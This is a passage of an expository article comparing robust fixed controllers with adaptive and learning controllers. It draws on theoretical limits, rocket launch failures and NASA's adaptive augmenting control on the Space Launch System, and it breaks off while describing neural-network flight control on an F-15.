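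Even with a perfect model, feedback cannot suppress disturbances at every frequency. For a loop with at least two more poles than zeros, which includes practically every physical loop, Bode's sensitivity integral states that

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable roots), with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

The unstable roots are those of the plant and controller before the loop is closed. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the plant and controller are both stable, the right-hand side is zero, so suppression at some frequencies requires an equal area of amplification at others. An unstable plant requires more amplification than suppression. The example plant has one unstable root, at 1, so its integral equals π for any stabilising gain.

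With b = 10 and k = 1.3, the loop cuts a steady disturbance to a twelfth of its size but amplifies a disturbance at about 1.3 cycles per second by a factor of 11. A better controller can spread the amplification more evenly, but only over frequencies at which the actuator can still respond. Suppose feedback has no effect above 10 radians per second, and the engineer wants a tenfold reduction in all disturbances below 1 radian per second. Then the loop must amplify disturbances at some frequency between the two by a factor of at least 1.8. Extending the tenfold reduction to 3 radians per second raises that minimum to 4.2. An adaptive linear controller faces the same limit once its gains have settled.

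### Plants outside the set

The third limit is that the guarantee does not cover a plant outside the stated set. If b is 13 instead of 10, the controller with k = 1.3 produces growing oscillations, and it cannot lower its gain. The engineer may not discover the error beforehand, because the margins are calculated from the same model. NASA (2003) found this problem after losing the X-43A, an experimental hypersonic aircraft, in June 2001. The mishap board did not blame any single factor, but it concluded that the control system was designed using flawed models that overestimated its margins.

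Three rockets lost in the 1990s are the usual examples. In *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) list the first Pegasus XL, the Conestoga and the first Delta III as launches that an adaptive element might have saved. They helped develop that element for NASA's Space Launch System, so their claim needs checking against what the rockets' makers and investigators reported.

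Pegasus is a small winged rocket that an aircraft carries aloft and drops. According to *GN&C for Pegasus® Air-Launched Space Booster*, accurate aerodynamic analysis and a robust controller gave the original version a stable autopilot on its first flight in 1990, without wind-tunnel data. Its manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, then lengthened the first stage by 140 centimetres and the second by 45 to carry heavier satellites. The first of these XL rockets failed in 1994. Warren Frick of Orbital explains in *Pegasus* (2002) that the company's computer simulations of airflow could not model these changes accurately. Wind-tunnel tests after the loss revealed the faults in the control laws. Spaceflight Now's *NASA's X-43A craft destroyed in launch failure* also reports that the failure was blamed on poor aerodynamic modelling. The same design approach therefore worked while the simulations were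 accurate enough, and failed when a change of shape made them inaccurate.

The Conestoga rocket broke up 46 seconds into its maiden flight in October 1995, and the first explanations did not blame the control design. The FAA's *U.S. Small Launch Vehicles* (1996) reports that the rocket's manufacturer, EER Systems, believed noise from an unknown source had upset the guidance system and caused needless course corrections. Aviation Week's *Erroneous navigation data cited in Conestoga failure* reports that EER called faulty data from the only inertial measurement unit the "root cause".

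In *The Value of Identifying and Recovering Lost GN&C Lessons Learned*, Dennehy, Labbe and Lebsock report that a mishap board of EER and NASA members reached a different conclusion. The rocket's structure twisted back and forth, its gyroscopes sensed the twisting, and the controller kept swivelling the nozzles in response. A notch filter should have removed this vibration from the signal. The engineers had centred the filter on about 4 cycles per second because their structural model predicted a vibration there, but in flight the vibration was at about 6.2. Such a filter needs the predicted frequency to be accurate to within roughly 10 per cent.

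The nozzle actuators dumped some hydraulic fluid overboard after every stroke. Because they moved far more than planned, one ran out of fluid and the rocket went out of control. The board's account is more convincing than the first one because it identifies a source for the unexplained oscillation, and flight telemetry shows both the vibration and the excessive nozzle movement. The controller used optimal gains from the LQ method, which the engineers had adopted after a simpler design failed to stabilise the structure. A controller designed by another method could also have failed with a model error this large.

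The Delta III also ran out of hydraulic fluid, in August 1998. Ten days later, Boeing (1998) announced that the control system's corrections for a slow rolling oscillation had "contributed to the situation". Once the fluid was gone and the steerable nozzles stopped moving, the oscillation died away, which is strong evidence that feedback had been sustaining it. But the nozzles had stopped in a position that eventually turned the rocket over.

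In its final findings that October, Boeing (1998) explained that its engineers had identified 56 modes, or patterns of vibration, in roll. In one of them, three solid-fuel boosters due to ignite in flight rocked together at 4 cycles per second. The engineers left this mode out of the control design because it was insignificant at liftoff, and because on the earlier Delta II the most significant mode at liftoff had remained dominant. On the Delta III, the boosters that ignited on the ground became lighter as they burned, and the 4-cycle mode became significant after 40 to 50 seconds. The rocket began to break up at about 72 seconds, after flying through a sudden change of wind.

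### Would an adaptive element have saved them?

The Space Launch System's adaptive element multiplies the ordinary controller's command by a variable factor. In the design that VanZwieten and colleagues describe for the early development cycles, this factor stays between 0.5 and 2. It rises when the rocket strays from a reference model, falls when the commands oscillate rapidly, and otherwise returns to 1. Such an element could therefore have responded to the kind of oscillation that emptied the hydraulic systems of the Conestoga and the Delta III.

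The most relevant test comes from Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, who simulated a typical large rocket in ten situations, using the same adaptive settings throughout. The ordinary controller lost the rocket in four of them, and the adaptive version kept control in all ten. Two of those four resemble the real accidents:

| Simulated error | Ordinary controller | With the adaptive element |
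|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamic moment three times the predicted value, with severe wind shear | Loses control | Raises the gain by about half and keeps control |
| First bending vibration 30 per cent slower than predicted and twice as strong at the sensor | Drives the vibration until the structure probably fails | Cuts the gain to nearly half and stays stable |

These results make the claim plausible, especially since Orr and VanZwieten did not tune the controller for each failure. But they did not simulate any of the lost rockets. The simulation covered only pitch, while the Delta III's instability was in roll and the Conestoga's vibration was a twisting motion. The Conestoga's real vibration was about 55 per cent faster than predicted, not slower. The simulation judged whether a rocket was lost by structural loads, not fluid consumption. It also switched adaptation on 10 seconds after liftoff,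 while the Conestoga's excessive nozzle movement began shortly after liftoff.

The claim is strongest for the Delta III. Its oscillation appeared well into the flight, and the controller was sustaining it, so a lower gain could have reduced both the oscillation and the use of fluid. But Boeing did not say in its announcements how far the gain was above the stable limit, and halving it might not have been enough. The same uncertainty applies to the Conestoga. For the Pegasus XL, Frick does not say whether the gain was too high, too low or wrong in some other way. If the rocket needed a different balance between its responses to angle and to rotation rate, scaling the whole command by one factor could not have provided it.

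A broader statistic supports adaptive control less than it seems to. Orr and VanZwieten write that advanced guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated 41 per cent of launch vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002. VanZwieten and colleagues cite the same review but apply the figure only to failures that began in other subsystems of reusable launch vehicles. In either version, the figure covers advanced guidance and navigation as well as adaptive control, and it leaves out any successful launches that adaptation might have spoiled.

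### The robust designer's reply

Each failure arguably had a remedy that needed no adaptation. Wind-tunnel tests revealed the Pegasus XL's faults after the loss and could have revealed them before it. Boeing's engineers already knew about the Delta III's 4-cycle mode, and their stability analysis reproduced the failure within ten days. Boeing said a software change could correct the instability. For the Delta III at least, a fixed controller that accounted for the missing 4-cycle mode would probably have been enough.

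The Conestoga's control designer asked for accurate vibration data and suggested hanging the rocket from elastic cords so that it could vibrate almost as freely as in flight. VanZwieten and colleagues say the rocket did not have a full vibration test. Dennehy and colleagues explain that it was apparently tested while clamped to its launch pedestal, and that only the first mode agreed reasonably well with the structural model. They think the hanging test would probably have produced accurate data, though it would have been slow and expensive.

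Adaptive controllers still need such tests. Orr and VanZwieten used a model of the nominal rocket to choose the frequencies at which their adaptive element detects oscillation and the limits on its gain. A large enough error in that model could make the element react to the wrong motion, or make its gain limits too narrow to correct the motion it was meant to.

The other fixed remedy, designing for a wider set of plants, would have been harder to do on the Conestoga. A filter that blocked everything from 4 to 6.2 cycles per second would have covered the error in the vibration's frequency. But wider filters usually add more phase lag at the lower frequencies that the controller needs for steering, and the engineers had already abandoned one design because the vibrations were too close to those frequencies. Perhaps no fixed controller could have covered the wider set and still steered the rocket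 adequately. If so, calculations with a realistic error bound would have shown this before launch, when the engineers could still have retested or stiffened the structure.

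## When can learning online beat the best fixed controller in theory?

If a set of plants is wide enough, no fixed linear controller stabilises all of them, however much performance the engineer gives up. A controller that learns while it runs sometimes can. A plant observed at discrete time steps shows how:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + bu(t),

where b is either +1 or −1 and the engineer does not know which. The figures for this plant are the author's own calculations. Without control, x doubles at every step. A fixed gain, u = −kx, multiplies x by 2 − bk at every step. If b is +1, x shrinks only when k lies between 1 and 3. If b is −1, k must lie between −3 and −1, so no single gain works for both.

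A more elaborate linear controller with constant coefficients fails too. Write it as u = −[n(z)/d(z)]x, where n and d are polynomials, z stands for a shift of one step and d has a leading coefficient of 1. The motions of the loop depend on the roots of

(z − 2)d(z) + bn(z).

The loop is stable only if every root has magnitude below 1. The polynomial is positive for very large z, so stability requires it to be positive at z = 2 too. But its value there is bn(2), which cannot be positive for both values of b.

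A learning controller needs only one step to find the sign of b. Any non-zero first command u(0) is enough, because b = [x(1) − 2x(0)]/u(0). The next command, u(1) = −2x(1)/b, brings x to zero. The first command is harder to choose. If x starts at 1, a command of −2 brings it to zero at once if b is +1, but sends it to 4 if b is −1. A first command of 0.01 avoids the risk of reaching 4, but x then rises to about 2 whichever sign b has.

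Disturbances require a larger probe. If a disturbance of up to W also acts at each step, the controller can be certain of the sign after one step only if the probe exceeds W. Otherwise, the opposite sign and a different disturbance could have produced the same measurement. Starting from rest, a probe just above W can move x to just over 2W, but x never exceeds W after that. Waiting to probe is worse, because once a disturbance has moved x to W, the next step can take it to at least 3W, whatever the controller does.

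One non-learning controller does work here. Its gain alternates between +2 and −2 at every step, so one of every two steps cancels x, whichever sign b has. The other step multiplies x by 4, so disturbances can repeatedly push x to 5W. A controller that learns allows only one such excursion, and it is smaller.

### Dual control

A. A. Feldbaum introduced the term dual control in 1960 for the trade-off between controlling a plant well now and learning about it, according to Rantzer's *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026). *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes the controller's two jobs as directing the state towards the objective and disturbing the process to learn how it responds.

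The jobs conflict because the best command for the next step may reveal nothing. Suppose the controller treats both signs of b as equally likely and chooses u to minimise the expected value of x² one step later. That value is 4x² + u², so the best command is zero. This gives no information about b, so the controller faces the same calculation at every step, and the command stays at zero while x keeps doubling. A controller that plans two steps ahead would instead use a tiny probe to learn the sign of b. Without disturbances, this lowers the expected x² at the second step from 16 times its starting value to zero.

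*Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (2026) notes that Åström and Helmersson studied cautious control and probing for an integrator (a plant that adds up its input) with unknown gain. Computing the ideal balance between caution and probing is much harder for larger problems, because the controller has to consider what it might learn from every possible command. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes the optimal dual controller as intractable in general.

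Rantzer found an explicit policy for one class of plants with a single input, where the engineer knows how the plant moves without input but not the direction or strength of the input's effect. In a simulation, the plant had one natural motion that grew by 10 per cent per step and another that decayed. It started close to the decaying motion, and the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration was not yet worthwhile. The controller then randomised its command for one step and quickly learned the input's effect.

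### How much uncertainty can any feedback handle?

Learning has limits even when the engineer allows every possible control rule. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied the plant

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where w is a bounded disturbance and f is an unknown function. In the simplest version of their assumption, the engineer knows only that f is not too steep:

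|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for every x and y.

L is called the Lipschitz constant. Feedback here means any rule that computes u(t) from the measurements so far, including nonlinear and time-varying rules. Xie and Guo proved that a single rule can keep the output bounded for every such f if L is less than 3/2 + √2, about 2.91. At or above that value, every rule fails for some f.

A fixed linear gain can guarantee stability only for L below 1, because f might be a straight line with any slope from −L to L. Learning therefore nearly triples the steepness that feedback can handle.

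Xie and Guo's controller estimates f(y(t)) from the past output nearest to y(t). Apart from the effect of disturbances, the error is at most L times the distance from y(t) to that output. When the distance is large, the controller steers the output toward the middle of the range of past outputs.

A worst-case sketch explains the limit. Let R(t) be the width of the range, and suppose the latest output has just extended it by R(t) − R(t−1). The nearest earlier output is that far away, so the estimate can be wrong by L times that distance. The next output can then miss the middle by the same amount and widen the range to

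R(t+1) = R(t)/2 + L[R(t) − R(t−1)].

This equation has solutions of the form zᵗ, where z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. At L = 3, one root is 2, so the range of past outputs can double at every step. Just below L = 2.91, the roots are complex, and the formula eventually gives a narrower range. The actual range cannot shrink, so by then new outputs must fall within the range already covered, where the controller's estimates are better.

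The exact limit depends on what the engineer does not know. Li and Xie found in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control* that, for plants with a single unknown parameter and bounded noise, a stabilising controller exists only if the plant's nonlinear growth rate is below 4. These results concern controllers that act at discrete steps. Xie and Guo note that stabilising feedback can exist for related continuous plants if the controller samples them often enough.

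### The average cost of learning

When learning is possible, engineers can compare its cost with the cost of a controller designed for the true plant. The difference is called regret. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, define it as

Regret(T) = [sum of c(x(t), u(t)) over T steps] − TJ*,

where c is a quadratic cost on deviations and commands, and J* is the lowest long-run average cost of any fixed linear controller designed with exact knowledge of the plant.

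A linear plant with dᵤ inputs and dₓ states follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where w is Gaussian noise. When A and B are unknown, the lowest achievable regret over T steps grows as √(dᵤ²dₓT), apart from logarithmic factors. A simple controller achieves this rate by re-estimating the plant at the ends of successively longer intervals, using the optimal gains for its latest estimate and adding random noise to its commands.

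The noise helps identify the plant, because data collected under good control can leave part of it undetermined, as in the earlier bursting example. While the controller uses u = Kx, the plants (A, B) and (A − ΔK, B + Δ) behave identically for any matrix Δ, since both have the same closed-loop matrix A + BK.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Noise with variance σ² adds a loss of about σ²T over T steps. It reduces the squared error in the estimates to about 1/(σ²T), and a controller based on those estimates loses about that much per step, or 1/σ² in total. The sum σ²T + 1/σ² is smallest at σ² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

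Suppose a fixed robust controller's cost per step is δ higher than that of the best controller for the true plant, while a learning controller has regret c√T after T steps. The learning controller has the lower total cost after (c/δ)² steps. With c = 10 and δ = 0.1, that takes 10,000 steps. If δ is only 0.01, it takes a million, and the plant may have changed by then.

Simchowitz and Foster's method must start with a controller that already stabilises the true plant. Their guarantee therefore covers improving that controller, but not finding a stabilising controller for a plant like the one with unknown sign.

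*Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) removes that requirement for a given family of models and shows that the growth of regret depends on the family. Regret may stay bounded, or grow logarithmically, as a power of T, or in proportion to T. The rate depends on how much the best controllers for two plants differ, compared with how easily the controller can tell the plants apart.

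Two of Liu's examples show the extremes. In the plant x(t+1) = u(t) + w(t+1), the best command is zero whatever the noise levels, so there is nothing to learn. In the other example, the sensor measures a random quantity z with some noise, while the cost also depends on an unmeasured quantity h:

h(t+1) = θz(t) + u(t) + noise.

The best command is −θy/4, where y is the sensor reading. But neither θ nor the command affects y, so the controller cannot learn θ from any amount of data, and regret grows in proportion to T. A learning controller has no advantage over a fixed one here. For models specified with exact numbers, Liu gives a procedure that determines the growth rate, so an engineer could in principle check whether learning will help before collecting any data.

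### Plants that are expensive to learn

The constant in the square-root rate can be very large. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) extends the unknown-sign problem to a chain of states. The command enters at one end, and each link passes on only a fraction μ of the signal. The state at the far end does not return to zero by itself, and the engineer does not know the sign of the last link. No single linear gain stabilises the plant for both signs, so the controller has to find the sign from a very weak signal.

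For a class of plants that includes such chains, any method that finds a stabilising gain with a failure probability of at most δ needs N samples, where

Nσᵤ² ≥ ½(1/μ)^(2κ−2) [(1−μ)/μ]² ln(1/3δ).

Here σᵤ² limits the average power of the commands, the disturbance has unit variance, and κ is the number of steps a command needs to influence every state. With μ = ½, σᵤ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a plant with κ = 5 may need at least 243 samples, and one with κ = 10 may need at least about 249,000. Tsiamis and colleagues also show that if κ grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the number of samples grows only polynomially.

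No fixed linear gain could stabilise both chains, so a fixed linear gain is still not a better choice. But an engineer who can determine the sign beforehand, from the wiring or a bench test, saves the controller a quarter of a million samples.

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, found exponential control costs even when there are no disturbances and each state variable has its own command. Their plant is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where A is a large random matrix. Setting u = −Ax would bring the state to zero in one step, but this requires knowing A. If A is unknown, the controller learns its effect only in the directions of past states and commands, and each new state has a component in an untried direction.

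With high probability, the squared size of that component at least doubles at every step for d/8 steps, where d is the number of states. With 800 states, the squared size of the state reaches at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, within 100 steps. The result applies to every controller that starts without information about A, including fixed ones.

Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm that eventually controls such plants well. It identifies the plant using very large commands, computes a stabilising gain and lets the state shrink before it begins to optimise. For strongly convex costs, which include the usual quadratic ones, its regret is at most the sum of an exponentially large start-up term that does not depend on T and a term that grows roughly as √T. The average regret per step therefore falls towards zero. A real actuator would reach its limit long before the algorithm finished identifying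 a large plant.

### Why low average regret does not ensure safety

Low regret, like the guarantees about average error discussed earlier, does not rule out a brief, destructive excursion. If the cost is x², a single excursion to x = 100 could add 10,000 to the regret, which equals √T when T is 100 million steps. A sluggish fixed controller may accumulate regret at every step without ever making a dangerous excursion.

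Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, therefore judges controllers by their worst peak. The plant is

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where x starts at zero, w never exceeds 1 in size, and a is constant but may have any value from −Δ to Δ. Ho proves that the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ, and that a learning controller achieves it. The best fixed gain for this symmetric range is zero, which lets x approach 1/(1 − Δ) when Δ is below 1.

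| Range of a | Worst peak with the best fixed gain | Worst peak with Ho's controller |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.9 to 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| −0.99 to 0.99 | 100 | 1.99 |
| −3 to 3 | Unlimited | 4 |

The author calculates that a repeating sequence of gains could keep x bounded for Δ up to 2, but not beyond. The learning controller therefore has a better guarantee on a narrow range of plants and can also cover a much wider range.

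Ho's controller tracks the interval of values of a that are consistent with the measurements so far, and acts as if a were at the midpoint. A measurement taken when the state is x narrows the possible values to an interval no wider than 2/|x|, so large deviations are more informative.

In the worst case, a disturbance first moves x from 0 to 1. The controller learns nothing about a from this, because a has only multiplied zero. An extreme value of a and another disturbance then take x to 1 + Δ. The controller can now determine a exactly, and x never exceeds 1 again. Ho proves that no other sequence of disturbances is worse.

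Deliberate probing makes this guarantee worse. A first command of size η raises the worst peak to 1 + (1 + η)Δ. A controller that explores for a while and then fixes its gain permanently has a worst peak of at least 1 + 2Δ when Δ is 1 or more. If its commands at x = 0 never exceed the disturbance limit, disturbances can cancel all of them, so the controller fixes its gain without having learned anything and its worst peak is unlimited.

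Probing did help in the unknown-sign example, even by the same measure of worst peak, because only a command can provide information about b, whereas any movement of x provides information about a. Ho does not claim that probing is always harmful. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) derives a best policy that balances exploration against immediate control for a game with accumulated quadratic costs and an input of unknown sign.

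### Worst-case guarantees for a learning controller

Robust design, which assumes the worst plant and the worst disturbance, does not always lead to a fixed controller. In *Minimax Adaptive Control for State Matrix with Unknown Sign* (Rantzer, 2019), the exact worst-case solution uses past data to estimate the sign of the state matrix. Once it has the sign, it behaves like an ordinary H-infinity controller.

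Rantzer (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems*, treats control as a game in which an opponent chooses both the disturbances and the true plant from a finite list. The controller tries to limit the total of

x² + u² − γ²w²,

written here for a plant with one state and equal weights on x and u. If that total stays bounded, γ limits how much the whole loop can amplify disturbances, including while it is still learning. The small-gain condition then extends the guarantee to some unmodelled dynamics. The stability theorems that Rohrs challenged did not give this protection.

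For the unknown-sign plant, Rantzer's rule keeps a running sum of [x(t+1) − 2x(t)]u(t). It uses u = −2x while the sum is zero or positive and u = 2x when it is negative. Each term equals bu² + wu, so the sum usually acquires the sign of b unless disturbances mislead it. By the author's calculation, Rantzer's theorem guarantees that

Σ(x² + u²) ≤ 87.5x(0)² + 169Σw².

If the engineer knew b, the same gain would give a bound of 5x(0)² + 5Σw². The learning controller's guarantee against disturbances is therefore about 34 times weaker, but no linear controller with constant coefficients has any guarantee for both signs of b. Since 169 is only an upper bound, typical performance may be much better.

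### When the plant keeps changing

These advantages of learning depend on the plant staying the same for long enough. If a in Ho's plant can change freely at every step, no controller keeps x bounded once Δ reaches 1, because the opponent can always choose the sign of a that makes the latest command harmful. When Δ is below 1, the best guaranteed peak is 1/(1 − Δ). A fixed gain of zero already achieves this, so learning cannot improve on it.

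A single change can also be dangerous after a long period of good performance. In a 2020 paper, Rantzer simulated a plant whose input changed sign after 10 steps. The controller took longer to adapt than it had at the start because the old data still supported the wrong sign.

In the unknown-sign example, this delay grows with the length of normal operation, because the running sum keeps all the old data. Suppose disturbances have a typical size of 1, and b changes sign when x is 1. If the change comes after 100 steps of normal operation, x reaches about 64 before the controller corrects for it. If it comes after a million steps, x reaches about 4,100. Discarding old data would shorten the delay, but a short run of disturbances could then more easily cause a wrong estimate when the plant had not changed.

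## How have the two approaches compared in flight, in factories and on robots?

Theory does not establish how often real plants are uncertain enough to need adaptation, or how often adaptation does harm when they are not. NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for the Artemis missions to the Moon, allows an unusually clean comparison because engineers can fly the same simulated rocket or test aircraft with and without the adaptive factor that multiplies the steering commands.

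### The adaptive factor on the Space Launch System

Roll, pitch and yaw each have their own factor, k, which is 0.5 plus an adaptive part kₐ. Orr and VanZwieten gave the original update law as

dkₐ/dt = a(1 − kₐ/1.5)e² − αkₐy − β(k − 1).

The first term raises the factor. In this term, e = 0.5γ + dγ/dt, where γ is the difference between the reference model's attitude and the rocket's. The second term lowers the factor when the steering command shows rapid activity, a sign that the controller may be shaking the structure or the fuel. The software measures this activity by filtering out the slow part of the command, squaring the rest, and smoothing the result with a second filter to give y. The third term, leakage, returns k to 1.

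The law also keeps k between 0.5 and 2. Its first term vanishes when kₐ reaches 1.5, where k is 2, and its second vanishes when kₐ reaches zero, where k is 0.5.

In their simulations, Orr and VanZwieten set a to 500, α to 50,000 and β to 0.05. By this author's calculation, with angles in radians, a steady attitude error of about 1.4 degrees holds k at 1.5, and rapid nozzle commands of typically only 0.06 degrees hold it at 0.75. Once the error and the commands have died away, k moves 63 per cent of the way back to 1 in 20 seconds.

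Leakage in the simple law pulled the gain towards zero, but on the rocket it returns the gain to a value that engineers have already designed and tested. The rocket's law also normally stays well away from the stability limit, whereas the MH-96 always adjusted its gain towards the highest usable value.

VanZwieten and colleagues explain that under the designers' main principle, "do no harm", the adaptive part had to add robustness outside the expected range of conditions without adding unacceptable risk inside it. Most adaptive designs add a correction to the existing command, but the designers chose to multiply it because engineers can read a multiplier's effect directly as a change in gain margin. The multiplier's early limits of 0.5 and 2.0 match the 6-decibel gain margin, a factor of two each way, that fixed launch controllers normally need. If the multiplier stuck at either limit on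 a normal rocket with exactly that margin, the loop would reach the edge of instability but not cross it.

That argument holds only if the factor is constant, and a changing gain can destabilise a loop, as it can in gain scheduling. NASA's engineers therefore also used the circle criterion, which gives a range within which a gain can vary at any speed without destabilising the loop. The test is conservative because it allows for variations that the adaptive law would never produce.

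The version that flew on Artemis I works slightly differently. It computes a target,

1 + Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ,

where yₑ measures tracking error, yₛ measures rapid activity, and Kₑ and Kₛ are constants. It holds the target between an upper and a lower limit and then smooths it with a second-order low-pass filter. The designers chose this filter because a simpler one let the factor cycle back and forth when the law drove it to its limits. They also added a filter that removes constant errors, so that one large, steady error cannot keep the factor at its maximum.

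### What the simulations could test

Ordinary simulations were a poor test of the adaptive factor. *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Wall, Orr and VanZwieten, 2014) reports 2,000 simulated flights up to booster separation, with random variations in mass, structure, wind and thrust. The factor hardly changed in pitch. In yaw it adapted mainly as the boosters burned out, when one can lose thrust before the other, and it adapted most in roll.

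A later review by NASA's safety engineers and the rocket programme reached the same conclusion. According to VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA’s Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, a typical set of simulations varied about 450 quantities, and the fixed controller handled every expected combination. Even when the team doubled most of the variations, adaptation made very little difference to performance, apart from improving yaw control during booster burnout.

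The team therefore wrote 48 cases to push the controller beyond its design range. In one, the controller caused a growing vibration in the structure. Without adaptation, the nozzle actuators moved so much that they reached their failure limit. With adaptation, they exceeded only a lower specification limit, near the end of the rocket's core-stage flight. This case was sensible to include because the Conestoga and the Delta III failed in a similar way, but engineers can write such cases only for failures they have thought of.

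To measure the benefit of adaptation, the team raised or lowered the fixed gain in a detailed simulation until the rocket became unstable. Adaptation increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8. For a controller with the minimum margin, a factor of two in each direction, an extra 5 decibels in each direction would widen the tolerable range of gain from fourfold to nearly thirteenfold, which a constant multiplier could not do.

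The extra margin was only 2.8 decibels while the rocket was injecting test signals into its own commands, because engineers had made the adaptation less sensitive during those periods. Adaptation also reduced the phase margin by about 5 degrees, against a guideline of 30, but only when the simulation included a severe delay. That loss still matters because delay was part of the problem on the X-15.

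The stability proof is less complete than the simulations. It covers the terms that raise the factor and return it to 1, but not the term that lowers it, which is the part of the law most relevant to the lost rockets. It also leaves out the limits on the nozzles' movement and speed. The proof required changes to the design, because the original law used one error signal to compute the factor and multiplied a different signal by it. For the lowering term, the engineers approximated the oscillation as a sine wave and used the result to choose filter settings and remove some unwanted behaviour.

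The review also found that adaptation had become more active than the "do no harm" principle allowed. Earlier changes to the algorithm had made the factor vary more during normal simulated flights. The reviewers recommended new settings to reduce this variation, but the designers had to balance that reduction against robustness in severe failures.

### From a fighter aircraft to Artemis

In 2013, NASA tested the controller on an F/A-18 fighter, flying 95 trajectories that resembled the rocket's. As Hanson, Miller and colleagues describe in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, an onboard computer simulated the rocket, including its bending, its sloshing fuel and various failures, and made the aircraft's pitch response match. On each run, the aircraft started with its nose about 35 degrees up and lowered it by 0.75 degrees per second for around 70 seconds.

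One group of tests used the bending of the F/A-18's own fuselage, which vibrates at about 9.5 cycles per second. A notch filter normally keeps this motion out of the pitch controller. VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues first measured the vibration in flight, then added a filter and delays that amplified it until the control loop became unstable (*In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode*). The adaptive controller suppressed the vibration.

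This is stronger evidence than a simulated vibration, because the engineers could not simplify the real fuselage. But they had chosen a degree of instability that adaptation could correct. The predicted loop gain was 3.3 decibels too high, so the factor had to fall below about 0.68, and its lower limit was 0.5. If the gain had been three times too high, the factor could not have fallen far enough.

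In another F/A-18 test, with a simulated bending vibration and too high a gain, the rocket's tip moved beyond its assumed structural limit of 5 feet in every run. Adaptation delayed this considerably but did not prevent it. The delay might still give a crew time to escape.

The Space Launch System first flew on 16 November 2022, without a crew, and adaptation stayed active until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the factors mostly stayed within 10 per cent of 1. Only the yaw factor moved further from 1, between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, when the boosters were burning out. The engineers had expected adaptation then, and the factor stayed well within the range seen in their simulations.

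Roll was more active than predicted during core-stage flight. Later analysis suggested that the cause was friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel, which the engineers had left out of their model. Simulations that included the friction also showed more activity. The discrepancy was harmless, but the adaptive factor had responded to something that even a careful model of the rocket omitted.

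The adaptive controller had little to correct on Artemis I. In NASASpaceflight's *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch* (2023), a member of the programme describes the performance as "down the middle of the road of predictions". The flight is therefore modest evidence that the adaptive factor does no harm on a normal flight, but almost no evidence that it can save a failing one. Even the first conclusion rests on a single launch, and a fault that caused trouble on half of all flights would have had a 50% chance of not appearing.

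On 1 April 2026 the rocket launched Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon and returned them safely (NASA, 2026). *NASA Prepares Artemis II Rocket with Crew Upgrades for Lunar Flight* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the rocket kept the main components of its predecessor. The adaptive factor was probably active, since it was part of the standard flight software, but this is an inference because the designers deliberately kept the option of switching it off.

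### When the pilot adapts too

NASA also considered letting astronauts steer the rocket by hand. The pilot would then act as a second adaptive controller, because a pilot who sees a growing error pushes harder on the stick and so raises the loop's gain. Hanson and colleagues had two test pilots fly 25 of the rocket-like trajectories by hand, some with the adaptive factor and some without it.

In three of the four comparisons with a normal simulated rocket, where adaptation should have made no difference, the pilots worked harder with it on and rated the rocket's tendency to oscillate the same or worse. Their stick movements were fast enough for the adaptive law to treat them as structural vibration, so it lowered the factor, which weakened the rocket's response. The pilots then pushed harder, which lowered the factor further.

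In the worst example, the simulated rocket hit wind shear and lost the use of two actuators. The factor swung between 0.5 and 2, when it should have stayed near 1 until the failure and then risen towards 2. The pilot reported oscillations that seemed to be growing. On a second attempt, the same pilot made gentler inputs, and the factor behaved much as it did under the autopilot. Hanson and colleagues doubt that relying on gentler inputs would work in an emergency, when pilots naturally become more aggressive.

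Combining adaptation with manual steering did help in some failures. When the gain was too high and fuel was sloshing, one pilot lost the simulated rocket after about 48 seconds without adaptation but completed the run with adaptation. In certain failures, pilots without adaptation outperformed the fixed autopilot but not the adaptive one. Hanson and colleagues recommended against using the adaptive factor with manual steering unless engineers changed the design, for example by filtering the pilot's commands.

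These tests show a weakness in the law, which is based on the assumption that rapid activity in the command means the gain is too high. That is usually true under the autopilot, but a pilot's corrections can produce the same activity when the gain is already too low.

### Neural networks on an F-15

Adaptation was less restricted on NASA's modified F-15. In 2006, engineers tested the aircraft with a small neural network in each of its pitch, roll and yaw controllers. The networks changed their weights in flight to reduce the error between the aircraft and a reference model. The engineers used three of the fixes that followed the Rohrs debate: dead zones, limits on the weights, and leakage proportional to the error.

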